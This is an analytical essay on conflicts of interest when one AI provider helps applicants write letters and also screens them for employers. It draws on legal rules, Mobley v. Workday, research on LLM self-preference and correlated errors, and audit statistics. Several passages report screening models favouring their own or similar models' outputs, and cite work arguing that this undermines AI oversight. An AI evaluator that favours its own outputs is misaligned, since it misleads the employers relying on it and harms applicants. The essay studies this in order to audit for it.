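A wrong evaluation can cause a loss that is nobody's gain, whereas a change in a house's price moves money between buyer and seller. Suppose an employer chooses between two applicants who would earn the same salary, one whose work is worth 130 and one whose work is worth 100. If a screening model ranks the weaker applicant first, that applicant gains a job and the other loses it, but the employer also loses 30 that nobody receives. Staying silent doesn't help, because the employer wanted advice on whom to choose. However,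 the provider can aim for accuracy, and the employer can later compare the evaluation with the person's work, while a dual agent has no such standard for setting a price.

Average effects are even less reassuring for evaluations than for home sales. If a screening model overrates half the applicants by a point and underrates the other half by a point, its average error is zero, but it may rank many of them in the wrong order. Researchers therefore have to check each verdict against evidence of the applicant's quality, just as Johnson and colleagues had to look beyond the average price.

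The comparison works better for the choice of buyer than for the price. An agent who shows a home to in-house clients first may sell it to someone who values it less than an outsider would. Carrillo made a similar point to Garza about private listings, arguing that a buyer who saves 1% on the wrong home is worse off than one who pays more for the right one. A hiring marketplace could cause the same kind of loss if it ranked paying subscribers above better applicants.

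Salary negotiations are the closest match to real estate sales, because both sides are negotiating a price. A provider serving both sides could adopt the dual agent's rules, keeping the employer's maximum and the applicant's minimum secret and advising neither side on a figure. It would no longer suggest that an employer open just above an applicant's minimum, but it also couldn't tell an inexperienced applicant that the offer was too low.

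## Rules for lawyers, auditors and credit rating agencies

The rules on dual agency in real estate apply a more general law about agents, set out in two sections of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. The American Law Institute published the *Restatement* in 2006 to summarise judge-made law for American courts. Section 8.03 bars an agent from dealing with the principal as an adverse party, or on behalf of one, in a transaction connected with the agent's work. For example, a purchasing manager can't also represent the supplier she is bargaining with.

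Section 8.06 lifts the ban if the principal consents. To obtain that consent, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose every fact that would reasonably affect the principal's decision. The consent must cover a specific transaction, or a specified type of transaction that one could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. An agent who acts for both parties must tell each that they also act for the other, and must disclose to each the facts that would reasonably affect that party's decision, unless the party already knows them or doesn't want to know them. Two clients can use that exception to keep their price limits secret from each other.

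A hiring platform would be unlikely to meet this standard just by saying in its terms that it also serves businesses. The applicant would need to know that the platform rates applications for the employer and how that might affect the applicant. But the platform owes this disclosure only if it is the applicant's agent.

### Lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct, which states adopt with changes. Under the ABA's *Rule 1.7*, a lawyer has a conflict if representing one client would be directly adverse to another. A lawyer also has a conflict if there is a significant risk that their own interests or their duties to someone else will materially limit what they can do for a client.

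The comments on the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Rule 4-1.7* (1985), which has nearly the same text, list four steps for lawyers: identifying their clients, determining whether a conflict exists, deciding whether the clients may consent to it, and, if so, consulting them and getting their informed consent in writing.

If a lawyer who handles a bakery's taxes also represents a landlord negotiating a lease with the bakery, the lawyer is opposing a current client, even though the tax work is unrelated. The lawyer may ask both clients for consent if it is reasonable to believe that both will get competent and diligent service. Both must then learn how the arrangement could harm them. If the landlord won't let the lawyer reveal something the bakery needs to know before it decides, the lawyer can't properly ask the bakery to consent.

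Some conflicts of interest are prohibited even if every client consents. For example, a lawyer may not represent two clients who are making claims against each other in the same lawsuit. Missouri's comments on the rule explain this by an institutional interest in the vigorous development of each side's case. A judge relies on each lawyer to find the weaknesses in the other side's argument, so having one lawyer argue for both sides would harm the court as well as the clients.

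The limits on representing both sides are less clear outside court. According to the Supreme Court of Missouri, a lawyer may help two entrepreneurs set up a business together, but may not represent negotiating parties whose interests are fundamentally antagonistic. The D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.7* is stricter and forbids lawyers to advance adverse positions in the same matter, even if the clients consent.

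A client can waive future conflicts in advance, but a general, open-ended waiver is usually ineffective because the client is unlikely to have understood the risks. It is more likely to be effective if the client often uses legal services and another lawyer has advised them on the waiver. A large employer might meet both conditions, but a job seeker who clicks "I agree" would not.

Lawyers may use the same knowledge for people with opposing interests. They can usually represent two competing companies in unrelated cases without asking either for consent, and can argue for one reading of a law in one court and the opposite reading in another. This becomes a conflict only if there is a significant risk that the work for one client will materially weaken the work for the other, for instance by setting a damaging precedent.

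### When a whole firm has the conflict

If a conflict of interest prevents one lawyer in a firm from taking a case, the others normally can't take it either. The comments on the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.10. Imputation of conflicts of interest* explain that a firm is "essentially one lawyer" for the purposes of loyalty. So even if the bakery's tax lawyer passed the landlord to a colleague, both clients would still have to consent.

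The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.10* (2023) makes two exceptions. One covers personal interests that don't present a significant risk of limiting the colleagues' work. The other covers a lawyer who brings a conflict from a previous firm. The new firm can keep the client if it screens the lawyer, who must take no part in the case and receive no share of the fee. The firm must promptly describe the screening to the former client in writing and answer any objections. If the former client asks, the screened lawyer and a partner must also certify at reasonable intervals that they are complying.

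The Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* lists an opinion that screening doesn't help with conflicts among lawyers who already work together. Nebraska's rule doesn't provide for screening even when a lawyer changes firms. Rules that allow screening only for a lawyer who changes firms probably do so because the newcomer's conflict concerns a former client. The main danger is then that the newcomer will reveal old secrets, which a barrier can address. Two partners who represent opposing current clients also share the firm's profits and an interest in keeping both clients, and a barrier between them doesn't change this.

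### Auditors

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present its finances. The company pays for the audit, but investors and lenders rely on it. If the audit firm has also done work that feeds into the accounts, it reviews its own work.

Suppose a firm's consultants value a client's subsidiary at $50 million, and the firm's auditors later judge it to be worth $30 million. To correct the accounts, the auditors have to tell the client that their own colleagues were wrong by $20 million, and the firm could lose the client and be sued. Even honest auditors who resist this financial pressure may miss such a mistake, because they use the same methods and assumptions as the consultants.

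The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, the year before it collapsed. Congress responded to this and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 forbids a firm that audits a public company to sell that company any of the following at the same time:

- bookkeeping and other services related to its accounting records
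- design or installation of financial information systems
- appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial services
- internal auditing on the company's behalf
- management or human resources functions
- brokerage, investment advice or investment banking
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

The board that oversees auditors can add to the list of prohibited services. Other services, including most tax work, are legal if the audit committee of the client's board of directors approves them in advance.

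The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, wrote detailed rules for each item. The rules allow the first five if it is reasonable to conclude that the auditors won't have to examine the results. The human resources rule bars the audit firm from searching for candidates for the client's executive jobs or checking their references. An auditor who had recommended a finance director would later have to judge that person's accounts.

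The evidence that these services made audits worse is weaker than the law might suggest. In 2004 the accounting researchers William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz compared companies that had to correct their published accounts with similar ones that did not. They found no significant link between corrections and the fees companies paid their auditors for information systems or internal auditing. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections. Self-review could still be harmful, because an auditor who overlooks a mistake also makes a later correction less likely. The ban therefore rests largely on reasoning about incentives, as the case against shared AI providers currently does.

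### Rating agencies

A credit rating agency gives an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Until about 1970, agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's sold their ratings to investors. They then began charging the companies and governments whose debt they rated, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

The conflict became more serious when banks began to pool thousands of home loans and sell slices of the pool to investors. The safest slice was the last to absorb losses, and the bank wanted the top rating, AAA, for as much of the pool as possible. A company that wants a better rating has to improve its finances, but a bank could change the loans in the pool or the size of the slices and try again. The agencies' analysts discussed these changes with the banks, and the agencies let the banks run versions of the rating models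 themselves.

Suppose a rating model uses only the average credit score of a pool's borrowers. In one pool, every borrower has a score of 620, and 15% of them will default. In another, half the borrowers have a score of 680 and a default rate of 8%, while the other half have a score of 560 and a default rate of 30%. The model rates both pools the same because both average 620, but 19% of the second pool's borrowers will default. If the second pool's loans are cheaper, a bank has an incentive to buy them. This is the same kind of reward hacking as writing ten cover letters and sending the one that scores highest.

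In 2011 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that more than 90% of the AAA ratings on securities backed by subprime loans from 2006 and 2007 had fallen to junk status. The agencies' advice to banks was only one cause. Their models also relied on data from years of rising house prices, and a bank that disliked a preliminary rating could take its business to a competitor.

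Credit rating agencies had argued for decades that they would never risk their reputation for one fee. That argument was more convincing when thousands of companies each paid for an occasional rating. By 2006 a few banks were each bringing many deals, so an agency that offended one could lose many fees, while investors would take years to discover that a rating was wrong.

In 2009 the SEC amended Rule 17g-5 to forbid a credit rating agency to rate a security if the agency, or anyone associated with it, has made recommendations to the issuer, underwriter or sponsor about its structure or assets. The rule still lets issuers pay for ratings if the agency discloses the conflict and has written procedures to manage it. Analysts who help determine ratings can't negotiate the fees, and since the SEC's 2014 amendments they can't take part in sales or marketing either.

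An AI provider that helps an applicant write a letter and then rates it for the employer is closer to the credit rating agencies before 2009 than to a lawyer or a dual agent in real estate, because it advises on what it will later judge. The provider compares favourably with the agencies in that the employer usually pays it too, and can often see within months whether a new employee is any good.

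The SEC's line between advice and feedback would be hard to apply to AI systems, however. A rating agency may still explain how it reached a preliminary rating, and the bank may revise the deal and resubmit it. An applicant needs only a score to choose the best of ten drafts. An AI provider could therefore follow the SEC's rule by never recommending changes and still let applicants practise against the system that will judge them.

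### Why the lines differ

| | Forbidden | Allowed with consent or disclosure | Allowed with separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Opposing sides of one lawsuit | Most other conflicts, with both clients' written consent | Under the ABA rule, a conflict that a new colleague brings from another firm |
| Auditors | The listed services for a company they audit | Other services, if the audit committee approves | No general exception for the listed services |
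| Rating agencies | Advice on the structure of a security they rate | Payment by the issuer, if they disclose and manage it | Rating work, if those who do it stay out of fees and sales |

Consent to a conflict of interest is most useful for lawyers, because their clients would bear most of the harm and can decide whether to risk it. Auditors and rating agencies write for investors who are not part of the contract. If a bank agreed to let an agency advise on a security and then rate it, the bank would be consenting to an arrangement that benefits the bank itself.

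Hiring falls in between. The employer relies on the verdict and can consent to a provider that also helps applicants, if it learns how many applicants used the help and how the help affects scores. The applicants who get the help can consent too. But the other applicants, who haven't been asked to consent, may lose the job to someone with a better practice grader. They are in a similar position to the investors, which is a reason not to rely on consent alone.

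Separating people within a firm works when the risk comes from what one person knows or earns. It can keep a newly hired lawyer's confidential information out of a case, or keep a rating analyst from considering the fee. For self-review, where a firm would be checking its own work, lawmakers preferred to send the work to another firm. That firm has its own income and may miss different errors, whereas two departments of one audit firm follow the same manual.

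### One lawyer, a firm or a reference book

How far these rules should apply to AI depends partly on what a shared model resembles.

A model that both drafts and grades an application letter is arguably like a single lawyer working for both sides, because the same parameters produce the letter and the score. If the model misreads a training certificate as a professional licence when it drafts the letter, it may well accept the same mistake when it grades the letter. A lawyer who drafted a contract and then checked it for the other side would have the same problem.

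Unlike an AI model, a lawyer has an income and a career to protect. Lawyers also remember what clients tell them, while a model has no information from other conversations unless the developer gives it access. Lawyers may argue opposite positions in different courts, so the bar doesn't consider it a conflict in itself for the same mind to serve opposing people. The comparison with lawyers fits best when one assistant with a shared memory advises both an applicant and an employer about the same job.

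A provider looks more like a law firm. It runs many separate conversations, as a firm has many lawyers, and it trains and instructs all the models and collects the money they earn. Information barriers can keep the conversations apart, but the provider still has two current customers with opposing interests. Under the bar's rules, that calls for consent, not just screening. The ABA also denies a screened lawyer any share of the fee, but a company can't exclude itself from its own revenue.

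The objection is that people hire a law firm for its loyalty, but may expect no more loyalty from a writing tool than from a word processor, which opposing parties use every day without anybody worrying. This objection is fair for a tool that corrects spelling, but weaker when a company advertises an assistant that will help its customer win the job.

On one view, a model is a reference book that both sides may use, just as two lawyers can consult the same dictionary without giving its publisher a conflict of interest. The Restatement's comments give this view some support, since they treat computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Chang's essay on the liability of AI vendors, *Algorithm as Agent*, likewise argues that a developer who merely publishes a model doesn't become the agent of an employer who runs it, because the employer has delegated nothing to the developer.

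Unlike an AI evaluator, a dictionary doesn't grade anyone. If judges used a dictionary to decide which brief was better, lawyers would start writing briefs to suit it, much as banks built pools to suit the rating models. The comparison is therefore a good answer to worries about loyalty when unrelated companies license one model, but not to the worry that the grades will be wrong.

When a company sells AI tools to both applicants and evaluators, law firms are the best comparison for deciding whom it serves, but auditors and credit rating agencies are better for deciding whether it can judge its own work.

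### Mobley v. Workday

American courts haven't decided whether a company that screens applications is the employer's agent. The leading case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was turned down every time. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination but didn't sue any of the employers.

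Federal laws against job discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Mobley, a job applicant, had plausibly alleged that Workday was an employer's agent. Employers had allegedly let Workday reject some candidates and advance others, which is traditionally the employer's job. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley had applied, which suggested that no person had made the decision.

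Lin distinguished this from software that takes no part in choosing applicants. If an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and discards the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent. She also asked what would happen if a vendor secretly designed its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer wouldn't know, so without liability for agents, it appeared that nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

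At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that Workday is an agent. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She also rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't alleged that it finds workers for employers or jobs for workers. LinkedIn does both, so that argument might be more likely to succeed against it.

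In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* explains that under that law an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not the employer is also liable. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on age discrimination, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

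On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. Workday describes itself as a software vendor that made none of the decisions. It says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. It also says that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

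Workday also stresses that each customer switches on and configures the features. That helps Workday argue that the applicants' cases are too different to try together, but it may weaken its argument that it isn't the employers' agent, because under the Restatement an agent acts subject to the principal's control. The usual objection to calling a screening vendor an agent is that employers can't see how its software works. Chang replies that employers keep control if they can reconfigure the software, override it or end the contract. He would also treat a vendor as an agent when recruiters can ignore its recommendations but almost never do.

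A final ruling against Workday would make it liable to applicants for discrimination, but wouldn't oblige it to promote their interests. Under section 8.03, an agent owes its duty of loyalty to the principal, which here is the employer. If courts applied that duty to screening vendors, a provider that serves both sides might need an employer's informed consent before helping people apply for that employer's jobs. Applicants would have the same right to refuse consent only if the drafting tool also made the provider their agent, a question *Mobley* doesn't address.

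## Keeping the two roles apart and testing for bias

Employers and providers can act before the courts rule. A provider can use different models for drafting and screening, or try to correct the screening model's preferences. An employer can test the tool it has bought, and both can tell applicants how the arrangement works. Keeping private facts from passing between applicants and employers also requires an information barrier, because none of these steps prevents it.

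### Using a different model for each role

If a provider uses one model for drafting and another for screening, it avoids self-preference only towards letters from its own drafting tool. Even then, the screening model may share the drafting model's tendencies and favour the same letters.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In another set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

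The researchers also had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 resumes fitted 30 jobs. They rated a quarter of the combinations by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was only 0.02 higher for two models from the same company, which could be due to chance. More accurate models made more similar errors.

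The figure of 0.65 probably overstates the overlap, because the human ratings contain errors too. If the human rater marks a resume two points too low, that adds two points to both models' measured errors. If the rater's errors were as large as each model's, and all three made their errors independently, the two models' measured errors would still have a correlation of 0.5.

Even if we take the 0.65 correlation at face value, using a different model from the one applicants practice with offers some protection. With errors of half a point, an applicant who submits the best of ten drafts would gain 0.50 points (1.54 × 0.65 × 0.5), compared with 0.77 if the practice grader and the real one were identical. This assumes that errors correlate as strongly across drafts of one letter as across different people's resumes, which Kim and colleagues didn't test.

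Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether models favour others that resemble them. Their measure of similarity starts from

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated (0.9² + 0.1²). If the actual figure is 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also depends on which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

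Nine models marked other models' answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small model was less accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% versus 51%). A provider that wants an independent screening model should measure similarity, not just check that the models have different names. The test questions had correct answers, so similarity may matter more or less when models judge cover letters.

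Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The benchmark was the majority view of 100 people for each pair. Any two models' errors had an average correlation *φ* of 0.391. The number of independent votes that *k* models are worth is then

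*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel. If two screening models' errors had a correlation of 0.65, the two models would equal 1.2 independent votes by the same formula, so the second model would add only a fifth of a vote.

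The second model may also be a worse judge. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) created pairs of resumes in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the resumes. Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 44% to 50%, mostly because it declined to choose. An employer who switched from Claude to Llama to avoid a self-preference of a tenth of a point would probably lose much more than it gained.

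Differences between models also matter when many employers screen the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. When the employers used a variety of models, about 20% got none. If every employer had used one model with the same instructions, the same 75% would have got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs.

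### Correcting the screening model

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce models' bias against human-written summaries. In the first, they told the screening model not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a resume, and to focus only on the quality of the content. In the second, they took a majority vote among the screening model and two small models, LLaMA 3.2 1B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, which had shown little or no self-preference. The last column of the table gives the calculated result of the vote if the small models chose at random.

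| Screening model | Bias before | With the instruction | With the vote | If the small models tossed coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% | 41% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% | 36% |

The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but its effect varied widely. LLaMA's bias fell by 49 points and DeepSeek's by only 12. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o picked its own summary in about 80% of pairs. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) examines a different bias, a preference for candidates who express trust in AI, and reports that prompts meant to remove that preference can reverse it.

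The vote looks more effective, but chance could account for 41 of the 52 points by which GPT-4o's bias fell. The small models hold two of the three votes, so they can overrule the large one whenever they agree. If each chose at random with even odds, they would agree half the time and settle the result by chance. The other half of the time, their votes would cancel out and the large model would decide. This would halve the bias without making any model fairer.

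The small models' choices do look nearly random. Xu and colleagues' regression predicts a model's choices from the measured features of the wording and from who wrote each summary. Its pseudo-*R*², which is 0 when these factors predict nothing and close to 1 when they predict almost everything, was 0.005 for LLaMA 3.2 1B, 0.059 for LLaMA 3.2 3B and 0.915 for GPT-4o. The small models may have responded to something the researchers didn't measure, but other evidence also suggests they are poor judges. When Chen and Xiao tested LLaMA 3.2 3B on fictional candidates of known ability, it put the stronger one first in 55% of pairs (confidence interval 49% to 61%).

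Xu and colleagues didn't measure accuracy after either correction. Their experiment couldn't have revealed a loss of accuracy in choosing between candidates, because both summaries in each pair described the same person. The loss from voting could be large. Suppose the large model picks the stronger candidate 96% of the time, as Claude Sonnet 4 did on average in Castleman and colleagues' test, and each small model does so 55% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

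0.96 × (1 − 0.45²) + 0.04 × 0.55² = 0.78

The employer would see mistakes rise from 4 to 22 in 100 pairs. It might still accept the increase if the bias did more damage, but it would need to know both figures.

Low bias alone doesn't make a good evaluator. Chen and Xiao also tested BM25, an older keyword-matching method. Rewriting the resumes changed only 4% of its decisions, far fewer than for any of the language models, but BM25 picked the stronger candidate just 49% of the time.

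Letting the model declare a tie is a less drastic correction. Castleman and colleagues gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates whose resumes differed in wording and in hints about race and gender. For software jobs, GPT-5 declined to choose in 98% of these pairs and Gemma 3 12B in 37%. An employer could then have a person decide the ties. But AI wrote both resumes in each pair, so the result doesn't establish whether GPT-5 would also declare a tie between a human-written resume and an AI-written one.

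A corrected model still leaves applicants free to practise against it, and the provider still earns money from both sides.

### An audit an employer could run

An employer can find out whether a tool favours certain writers without knowing why. The employer needs the tool, set up exactly as in real use, and a way to submit test applications. The test should keep the candidates the same and vary only who writes their letters, as Pagan and colleagues did.

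The employer could start with a few hundred past applicants for one type of job who agree to take part, and remove their names. For each applicant, a person writes one letter and different models write others from the same facts. The models should include a free chatbot and, if the employer can identify it, the screening model. Somebody then has to check that no letter adds or omits a qualification. Chen and Xiao's checking program rejected 5 of their 510 resume versions.

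The tool scores each applicant's record first without a letter, then with each letter in turn. The scores without a letter show how applicants would rank if nobody had help. If letters from one model add 0.3 points to these scores on average and letters from another add 0.1, the choice of model changes the score by an average of 0.2 points.

To separate such a difference from chance, the tool should score each letter several times. The number of applicants needed to compare two writers is about

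*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*τ*² + 2*σ*² / *m*) / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest average difference worth detecting, *σ* is the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same letter, and *m* is the number of times the tool scores each letter. The term *τ* measures how much the true difference between the two writers' letters varies across applicants. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ*.

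Suppose *σ* is 0.49 (as it was for DeepSeek V4 Flash in Pagan and colleagues' study), *τ* is 0.4, and the employer wants to detect a difference of 0.1 points.

| Scores per letter | Applicants needed | Total scores for two writers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 502 | 1,004 |
| 4 | 220 | 1,760 |
| 20 | 145 | 5,800 |

Scoring each letter four times instead of once cuts the number of applicants needed by more than half. This is usually worthwhile because a score costs far less than a human-written letter. Going from four scores to 20 saves only another 75 applicants. If the smallest difference that matters is 0.2 points, the employer needs a quarter as many applicants. A pilot with about 30 applicants would give realistic values for *σ* and *τ*.

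An average difference harms applicants only if it moves some of them across the cut-off, so the employer should count these cases too. For this count it should use single scores instead of averages, because the tool probably scores a real applicant only once. Suppose 30 of 220 applicants pass with one writer's letter but not with the other's. Writer A's letter is the one that passes for 22 of them, and writer B's for 8. If the choice of writer made no difference, the split should be about even. The test statistic is

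(22 − 8) / √30 = 2.6

This is above 1.96, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The employer would need about 260 applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting an imbalance of this size. It should also have the tool score each letter twice and count how many applicants cross the cut-off between the two scores. If 25 do, the tool's inconsistency is a bigger problem than its bias toward certain writers.

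Writer A may write better letters, so people who know the job should compare a sample without being told who wrote each one. If the tool picks writer A's letters more often and these readers don't, the employer has found a bias. Distinguishing a 60–40 preference from an even split takes about 194 pairs, more than twice as many judgments as Xu and colleagues collected for each comparison.

The audit should also measure accuracy, especially before and after a correction. The employer can use Castleman and colleagues' method of removing one required qualification from a resume that meets the job's requirements, so that it knows which version is stronger. It can then pair the stronger version with a human-written letter and the weaker one with a letter from the screening model, and later swap the letters. A good tool will pick the stronger candidate both times. Castleman and colleagues found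 lower accuracy on real resumes than on artificial ones, so the employer should treat its own result as optimistic.

A passing result applies only to the version the employer tested. The employer has to repeat the audit when the vendor changes the model or the instructions, so the contract should require the vendor to announce such changes. The audit also can't show whether the provider passes on private information, so the employer needs the separate test with planted secrets to check for that.

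### What to tell each side

Employers need to know roughly how many of their applicants use the provider's writing help and how much it changes those applicants' scores. A provider could also tell employers which applicants had help, but employers might then penalise people who used it to correct their grammar and miss those who used another company's tool. Applicants should learn, before they type anything, whether the employer uses the provider's ratings and who can read their conversations. They also need a way to apply without the provider's writing tool, since consent means little if refusing rules them out.

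Disclosure can make advice worse, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly, with help from advisers who had examined it more closely. The estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, while other advisers earned more when it was high.

Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those with an incentive to push estimates up suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew discounted the advice, but not enough. Their average estimate was about $18, compared with about $17 for those who didn't know, and they earned less. The researchers suggested that advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or because they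 felt free to do so once the estimators had been warned.

Later results are mixed. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found a similar effect in 2011 with estimates of house prices. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters, in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (2013), found that disclosure did not change how truthful the advice was. In a 2013 study, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict, but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly to avoid seeming distrustful. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. Disclosure worked best in Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), where advisers could avoid the conflict. Many did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it.

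These experiments involved people advising people. Disclosing a conflict in the terms of service doesn't directly change how a screening model behaves, but it might make the managers who decide how to tune the model feel free to exaggerate. Employers are in much the same position as the estimators. If they learn only that a conflict exists, they have to guess how far to discount the scores. An audit figure, such as "letters from our tool score 0.2 points higher", gives them a specific amount to correct for. The 2014 result also suggests that a disclosure rule may help mostly by leading some providers to serve only one side.

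### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI tools for recruitment, such as CV-sorting software, as high-risk (European Commission, *AI Act*). Providers must manage risks, test the training data for discrimination, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Employers must tell applicants that they are using such a tool. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation signed on 8 July (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, timeline updated October 2026).

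New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether they rely on their tools heavily enough for it to apply.

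Colorado repealed its AI Act on 14 May 2026, before it had taken effect, and replaced it with a narrower law, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, including hiring. Lenders must disclose their use of AI, show rejected customers the data behind the decision and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). Similar rights could help a job applicant find out that a screening tool had misread their resume, but not that it had marked the resume down for its style.

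Colorado published draft rules on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that companies will have too little time to comply. The state has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which are unlikely to include a mild preference for letters written by one model.

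California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated tools and require employers to keep the related records for four years. They also allow courts to consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias. Separate state privacy regulations take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. They require companies to give notice before using automation in place of human judgment for decisions such as hiring, and give people a right to information about how it was used. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the privacy regulations apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, which excludes many smaller ones.

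None of these laws specifically regulates companies that serve both applicants and evaluators, or requires a test for bias based on which writing tool an applicant used. The EU's accuracy requirement comes closest, since a tool that ranks people by their choice of chatbot is less accurate than it could be. Discrimination law may also apply indirectly. If older applicants use AI less often and a screening tool marks down letters written without it, the tool may reject older people at a higher rate, which is the kind of harm alleged in *Mobley*.

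Xu and colleagues propose that outside auditors test hiring tools for self-preference. The auditor would have to run an experiment in which the same candidate applies with letters written using different tools. Adding a category to New York's audits wouldn't be enough, because those audits normally use data on real applicants, and employers rarely know which tool each applicant used. Even if they did, people who use different tools may also differ in ability.
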